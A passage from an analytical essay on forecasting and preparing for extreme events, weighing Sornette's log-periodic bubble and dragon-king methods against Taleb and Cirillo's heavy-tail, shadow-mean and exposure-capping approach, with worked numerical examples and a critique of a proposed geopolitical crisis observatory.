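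The table also supports Sornette on one point. For both peaks, only the third fit has m and ω inside the published ranges, and its date is nearly right. Discarding implausible curves before choosing the best one would therefore have improved both forecasts. But Brée and Joseph ended the data for every fit on the day of the peak, so the fits test whether the formula can describe a bubble that is about to end. They don't show what date it would have given a few months earlier.

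### The reply from Sornette's group

Jiang and colleagues accept that anyone can fit the formula to any series of prices, so they fit it over many periods with different start and end dates. For any values of t_c, m, ω and φ, simple algebra gives the best A, B and C, so the computer searches for only four numbers instead of seven. The researchers discard a curve unless B is negative, m is between 0 and 1, and the critical time is later than the last observation. The spread of the critical times from the remaining curves gives the forecast window.

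The share of periods that pass this filter may itself be informative. In the sealed forecasts of 2009, 69 of 212 periods passed for Brazilian shares, but only 11 of 619 passed for the European bonds, the only forecast that clearly failed. The group later developed a "bubble index" that measures how well the formula fits, and reported that the index would have kept the bonds off the list. But they built the index after seeing that forecast fail, so only later forecasts can test it.

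Later work by Sornette and Zhou also excluded curves that fall during the bubble, which removes the contradiction with the theory. But this constraint can also cause missed warnings. Brée and Joseph report a test in which Graf von Bothmer and Meister applied the constraint and a range for ω to three-year stretches of the Dow between 1912 and 2000. Together, they gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 stretches that were followed by a crash within a year.

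In 2002 Sornette and Zhou made a well-known forecast that the American stock market would follow a downward log-periodic path, and it did not. The economists Lux and Rosser cited this as evidence against the method. Jiang and colleagues, from the same group, reply that following a decline, which they call an antibubble, is a different task from dating the end of a bubble. They compare the first to predicting when a person will die and the second to predicting when a pregnancy will end.

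The distinction is reasonable, since a decline has no critical time ahead of it. But it should also apply to successes. Sornette's 2009 paper cites a January 1999 forecast that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by 50% that year, and the index rose by more than 49%. That forecast came from the antibubble method, so it cannot support the method for dating the end of bubbles.

### How many alarms are right

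In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999), Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit examined eight crashes between 1929 and 1998. They knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that had followed a long bubble without showing the pattern. Even if they were right, an investor needs to know how often the pattern leads to a crash, and that share can be much lower than the share of crashes that showed the pattern.

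Suppose 5% of periods end in a crash, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those periods and in 20% of the others. Of 1,000 periods, 50 end in a crash, and the alarm goes off in 40 of them. It also goes off in 190 of the other 950 periods. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, are followed by a crash.

| Periods that end in a crash | Crashes caught | Quiet periods with a false alarm | Alarms that are right |
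|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |

Catching every crash would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a quarter of its level would raise that share from 17% to 46%. Studies that begin with a list of crashes and look for the pattern before each one measure only the share of crashes caught (the table's second column). They don't measure the false-alarm rate (the third column), which matters more. False alarms are a bigger problem for a group that scans thousands of series a week. With 2,000 series and a false-alarm rate of only 1%, each scan would produce about 20 false bubbles.

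An alarm that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the original example, the chance of a crash rises from 5% to 17% after an alarm and falls to 1.3% when there is none. That could justify a cheap precaution, such as reducing debt, but not a large bet on a particular month.

### Circuits that give warning

The evidence for a usable warning is much better in the laboratory. In 2013 Cavalcante and colleagues worked with chaotic electronic circuits, whose behavior follows fixed rules but is very sensitive to small disturbances. *Black swans, dragon-kings, and the power of predictability* (Physics Today, 2013) describes how two such circuits, when connected, stay in step most of the time. The extreme events are the moments when they fall out of step. The researchers could predict these moments and prevent them by applying a tiny voltage at the right time.

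Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events*, explain in general terms why this can work. A chaotic system spends most of its time within a familiar range of states, but that range contains small unstable regions where a disturbance that would normally die out grows rapidly. If observers can measure the system's state and recognize when it enters such a region, they have a warning before the extreme event and a chance to prevent it with a small correction.

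Researchers tested whether they could predict the occasional violent bursts of energy loss in a simulated turbulent flow. They used successive snapshots of the flow to calculate how fast small disturbances had been growing, and gave this measure to a neural network as a warning sign. The network could predict bursts substantially further ahead than one that used only the past record of energy loss. The method needed snapshots of the flow but not its equations.

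They also cite work in which bursts of similar size differed greatly in predictability, depending on how they arose. This supports Sornette's view that the process behind an event matters more than its size.

Market forecasters, by contrast, see prices and trades but not who is imitating whom, so they have to infer the market's state from the same prices they are trying to forecast. Unlike a circuit, investors can also read a forecast and act on it. The Zurich group gave "speculation" as one of its reasons for sealing its forecasts. Secrecy kept the forecasts from influencing prices, but nobody outside the group could use them as a warning.

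## What the answer changes in risk estimates and preparation

Planners have to decide how much protection to build, whether or not anyone can predict when the next extreme event will happen. Suppose a system produces 100 events a century above size 1, with a tail exponent α of 1.5. The expected number above size x is then 100/x^1.5 a century. The table compares this system with two alternatives. One adds a second process that produces one event a century above size 100, and the other has a single process with a heavier tail.

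| Model | Events a century above 10 | Above 100 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process, α = 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| The same, plus a second process | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.003 to 1, depending on the second process's ceiling |
| One process, α = 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A dyke that holds back floods up to size 100 would fail about once in 1,000 years under the first model and about once a century under the other two. An engineer deciding whether to build it needs to know the rate, but not whether that rate comes from a second process or a heavier tail.

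The expected frequency of events above size 1,000 depends on which explanation is right. The two single tails give frequencies that differ thirtyfold. The second process would add no events of that size if its events never exceed 500, but if half of them exceed 1,000, it would add one every two centuries, five times the rate under the heavier single tail.

A wrong guess about that ceiling can be dangerous. Sornette and Ouillon describe hazard calculations for the Tohoku region of Japan that relied on the characteristic-earthquake hypothesis, which assumes a typical size for large shocks. Under those calculations, a magnitude 9 earthquake seemed practically impossible, but one struck in March 2011. A power law without that ceiling would at least have allowed for it.

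### How slowly the evidence arrives

The 100 ordinary events are enough to tell whether α is 1 or 1.5. The standard error of the estimate is about a tenth of α, and an α of 1 would produce about ten events above size 10, compared with about three for an α of 1.5. But ordinary events contain almost no information about a second process that produces only giant events.

Evidence about how often the largest events occur has to come from the record of those events. Suppose events above size 100 occur at random, at an average rate of either 0.1 or 1 per century. The chance of exactly one such event in a century is 9% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher rate, so one event favors the higher rate by about 4 to 1. The chance of no such event in a century is 90% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher rate, so each empty century favors the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1. Starting from even odds,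 it takes about 3.3 empty centuries to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

Prior beliefs can outweigh evidence this weak. Someone who starts by thinking the lower rate is ten times as likely, and then sees one giant event in a century, should still favor the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1.

Decades without a very large war are weak evidence that such wars have become less likely. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* reports that, over 2,000 years, conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average. If their rate had halved after 1945, it would take about 560 years without another such conflict for the evidence to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1.

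Combining records from several similar systems can shorten the wait. Ten independent systems would provide evidence ten times as fast, so 33 years without an event would be enough. Nuclear engineers count reactor-years for this reason, although the gain is smaller when one shock can hit several systems at once, as at Fukushima.

### Why a fitted tail can miss a second process

Insurers and engineers often estimate rare risks with extreme value theory. They fit a curve to events above a high threshold and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. Wheatley and Sornette warn that the theorems behind this method do not apply when the extreme tail contains a separate population of events.

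Fitting one power law to events from two processes can underestimate the rate of large events. Suppose a century has 100 ordinary events of typical sizes and one event of size 300 from the second process. A power law fitted to all 101 events has an α of about 1.4 and predicts 0.16 events a century above size 100, but the true rate is 1.1. The largest event barely changes the fit because the 100 ordinary events outweigh it.

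Raising the threshold to 10 leaves three ordinary events and the giant one in the sample. The fitted α falls to about 0.74, and the predicted rate above 100 rises to 0.7 a century, which is much closer to the true rate. But the same curve predicts 0.13 events a century above 1,000. If the second process never exceeds 500, that is about 40 times the true rate.

The theorem may still describe events larger than any the second process produces, but a real record has few or no events that large to fit.

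Wheatley and Sornette recommend modeling the unusual tail separately, at least as one scenario among several. Even a planner who gives the second process only a 10% chance should estimate 0.2 events a century above size 100, twice the rate from the ordinary process alone.

### Averages when the tail has a ceiling

A power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite average, which is no use as an estimate of the expected loss because real losses have a limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a company, for example, cannot lose more than its value. Their method estimates the average, which they call the shadow mean, in three steps.

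1. Choose a lower limit L and a ceiling H, and replace each size y with z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).
2. Fit a power-law tail to the new values, which have no ceiling.
3. Convert the fitted curve back to the original sizes and calculate its average between L and H.

The replacement hardly changes events far below the ceiling. With L at 1 and H at 10,000, an event of size 100 becomes 100.5, but one of size 9,000 becomes about 23,000. The resulting average is

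L + (H − L)·e^k·k^α·Γ(1 − α, k), where k = ασ/H.

Here σ is the scale of the fitted curve and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software can calculate.

For the example's heavier tail, with α at 1, a ceiling of 10,000 gives an average size of 9.6, or about 960 a century. A ceiling of one million gives 14.2, or about 1,420 a century. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold raises the average by only about half. With α at 0.5, the same increase would raise the average tenfold.

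The average of past events is usually lower than the shadow mean because most records do not yet contain the rarest and largest events. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a recorded average of 13.9 million deaths and a shadow mean of 20.1 million. For wars with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. Across the thresholds they tried, the shadow mean for wars was 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average.

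Cirillo and Taleb cap the deaths from a single war at the 2015 world population, 7.2 billion. Raising the cap to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by only 9%. But no war in their data killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time, and using that share as the cap would cut the shadow mean by almost half, to about 20 million, which is close to the recorded average. They argue that modern weapons and global connections could bring a war much closer to the full cap than any in the past. Choosing a cap therefore requires a judgment about technology that cannot be made from the death counts alone.

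The shadow mean also assumes that one smooth tail runs from the threshold to the ceiling, so a second process would distort it just as it distorts other tail fits.

### Limiting exposure

Taleb's practical advice starts from the unreliability of such estimates. Cirillo and Taleb accept that epidemiological models help explain how outbreaks develop, but say that governments should never base precautions on their average forecasts, because small errors in the assumptions compound into enormous ones in the outcome. They want planners to look at the worst cases instead. They cite the Netherlands, where engineers used extreme value theory to estimate the highest sea levels when deciding how high to build dykes. They also object to comparing pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, since a fall does not cause more falls.

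A limit on exposure makes the choice of model less important. The table shows the average total loss per century in the example, with and without a cap of 100 on the loss from any one event. It assumes that events from the second process average 300.

| Model | No cap | Cap of 100 per event |
|---|---|---|
| One process, α = 1.5 | 300 | 280 |
| The same, plus a second process | 600 | 380 |
| One process, α = 1, ceiling of 10,000 | 960 | 560 |

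Raising the ceiling in the last row to one million would increase the uncapped loss to 1,420 but leave the capped loss at 560, so with the cap the planner does not need to know how large the largest events can be.

Capping losses by contract does not always limit the total loss. Taleb and Cirillo note that reinsurers, who insure insurance companies, usually cap each contract but may sell many contracts covering the same source of risk, so their total loss can still be huge. A cap can also leave someone else to bear the rest of the loss. No contract can cap the deaths from a pandemic, so governments have to limit exposure physically, for example by reducing contact early.

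### Watching for a change of regime

Sornette proposes monitoring the system for signs that it is entering a state in which dragon-kings can occur. Sornette and Ouillon list several signs from the theory of abrupt transitions. The system may recover more slowly from small disturbances, its fluctuations may grow, and distant parts may start to move together.

They also propose simulators in which decision makers could practice managing crises, as pilots do in flight simulators. The proposal builds on work by Dietrich Dörner and colleagues, who had people manage complex systems in simulations. The participants failed more often than they succeeded, and in similar ways. They questioned their assumptions less as time went on, and when they saw no immediate bad effect, they assumed all was well. EPJ's *Mitigating disasters by hunting down Dragon Kings* (2012), a summary of the proposal, presents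 the simulators as a way to learn how to read warning signs and steer a system away from a crisis.

Monitoring is worthwhile only if a second process exists and gives warning. Suppose the second process produces one event a century, and an alarm sounds in 80% of the years with such an event and in 5% of other years. A century then has, on average, about five false alarms and 0.8 correct ones. If each precaution costs 10 and halves the damage from an event that would otherwise cost 300, the precautions cost about 58 a century and prevent damage of 120.

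If the largest events instead belong to a single tail with α at 1 and have no precursors, the same monitor costs about 50 a century and prevents almost no losses. The cap of 100 would still prevent a loss of 400. The strongest argument for Taleb's approach is that a cap doesn't depend on identifying the process correctly. The argument for Sornette's is that many exposures have no practical cap, so a warning may be the only way to reduce the damage.

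The accountability that Sornette and Ouillon want to restore does not require a forecast. A company that builds a reactor behind a low seawall can be responsible for the result even if the timing of the tsunami was pure chance, because it knew what the wall could withstand. If the tsunami was predictable, the company also had a duty to act on warnings.

### The proposed crisis observatory

*Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (Sornette, 2026) extends the monitoring program to wars and political crises. Sornette proposes that large news organizations build a system to diagnose when a region has become so unstable that a small shock could set off a large crisis. The system would not be designed to predict the date of the crisis.

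The monitoring system would have four layers. The first collects data such as news, social media posts, market prices and official statements. The second calculates measures from the data, including how polarized the discussion is and how much of it responds to earlier discussion instead of new events. The third uses these measures to estimate how close the social system is to an abrupt change. The fourth produces conditional risk maps, which show where a given kind of shock would be most likely to spread.

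The proposal also describes a mechanism that makes warning harder. A system that always returns to its normal state can still greatly amplify a disturbance before it does. For example, suppose two quantities each decay at a rate of one per day, and the second also raises the first at a daily rate of 20 times the second's level. A disturbance of size 1 in the second then makes the first climb to 7.4 after one day, before both die away. If that temporary surge crosses a threshold, the system may change state without first showing the usual signs of instability. Sornette therefore wants the observatory to measure the connections between countries, groups and media as well as the trends.

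Sornette's main evidence that such a system is feasible comes from the 2026 war in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chinese firms were combining AI with public data to sell information that they claimed could "expose" the movements of American forces. According to Asia Society's *China 5*, one of them, MizarVision, reportedly used satellite images, aircraft signals and ship tracking to follow American carrier groups before operations began. On 5 April the American government asked private companies to restrict satellite images of sensitive areas.

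This case shows that outsiders can see military preparations, but not that anyone can measure a region's instability. Moving ships and aircraft are visible signs of a decision a government is already carrying out, whereas the observatory is supposed to detect feedback that no one planned. The firms' claims about their products are also marketing.

The proposal's other case is the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20% of the world's oil supply. Sornette writes that a properly configured observatory "would have identified" a growing link between military and energy news beforehand, but he presents no measurements of that link. Planners could have known about the vulnerabilities he lists, such as little spare oil production and few alternative routes, without analyzing news. He calls the crisis a dragon-king without comparing its size to a null model.

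The proposal also cites Sornette's Financial Crisis Observatory as a model. That observatory's published forecasts of market bubbles had a mixed record, but they included dates that outsiders could check. A map of what would happen after a certain kind of shock can be tested only when such a shock occurs, so evidence about the map's accuracy would accumulate slowly. Sealed ratings for many regions, with a scoring rule fixed in advance, would speed this up. Researchers could then check whether shocks of similar size spread further in the regions rated unstable.

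Sornette suggests prediction markets as an additional source of warnings, and their prices could also serve as a benchmark for the observatory's forecasts. On Kalshi, a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran by March grew into a $54 million market. If the observatory's forecasts were no better than such prices, its extra measurements would add little. Sornette notes that some traders may have inside information, which complicates the comparison.

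### Measures that make sense under either view

Some precautions work whether the largest events come from one process or two. Weakening the links that let one failure cause another reduces ordinary cascades and makes runaway ones less likely. Backup systems that do not share a weakness help for the same reason.

Spare capacity is useful against any large shock. More spare oil production and alternative shipping routes would reduce the harm from a closed strait, whether the cause was an accident, a planned attack or an escalating crisis. Planners can also test their defenses against an event several times larger than predicted from the fitted curve, in case a second process produces the largest events or α is badly estimated.

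Better records are inexpensive and help both sides of the debate. Regulators can require companies to report near misses and protect employees who report them. Sornette stresses that organizations often conceal warning signs or fail to pass them on. Someone who expects a single power law needs the same reports to estimate its exponent, α.

Monitoring is worth adding where the response to an alarm is cheap, such as inspecting equipment, but it is a poor reason to remove permanent protection. In the example with a second process, the chance of an event above size 100 is about 1.1% in any year. If the monitor works as assumed, the chance in a year without an alarm is about 0.3%. It is not zero because the monitor misses some events from the second process and all those from the ordinary one. If the monitor has no predictive skill, the chance in a year without an alarm is still 1.1%.
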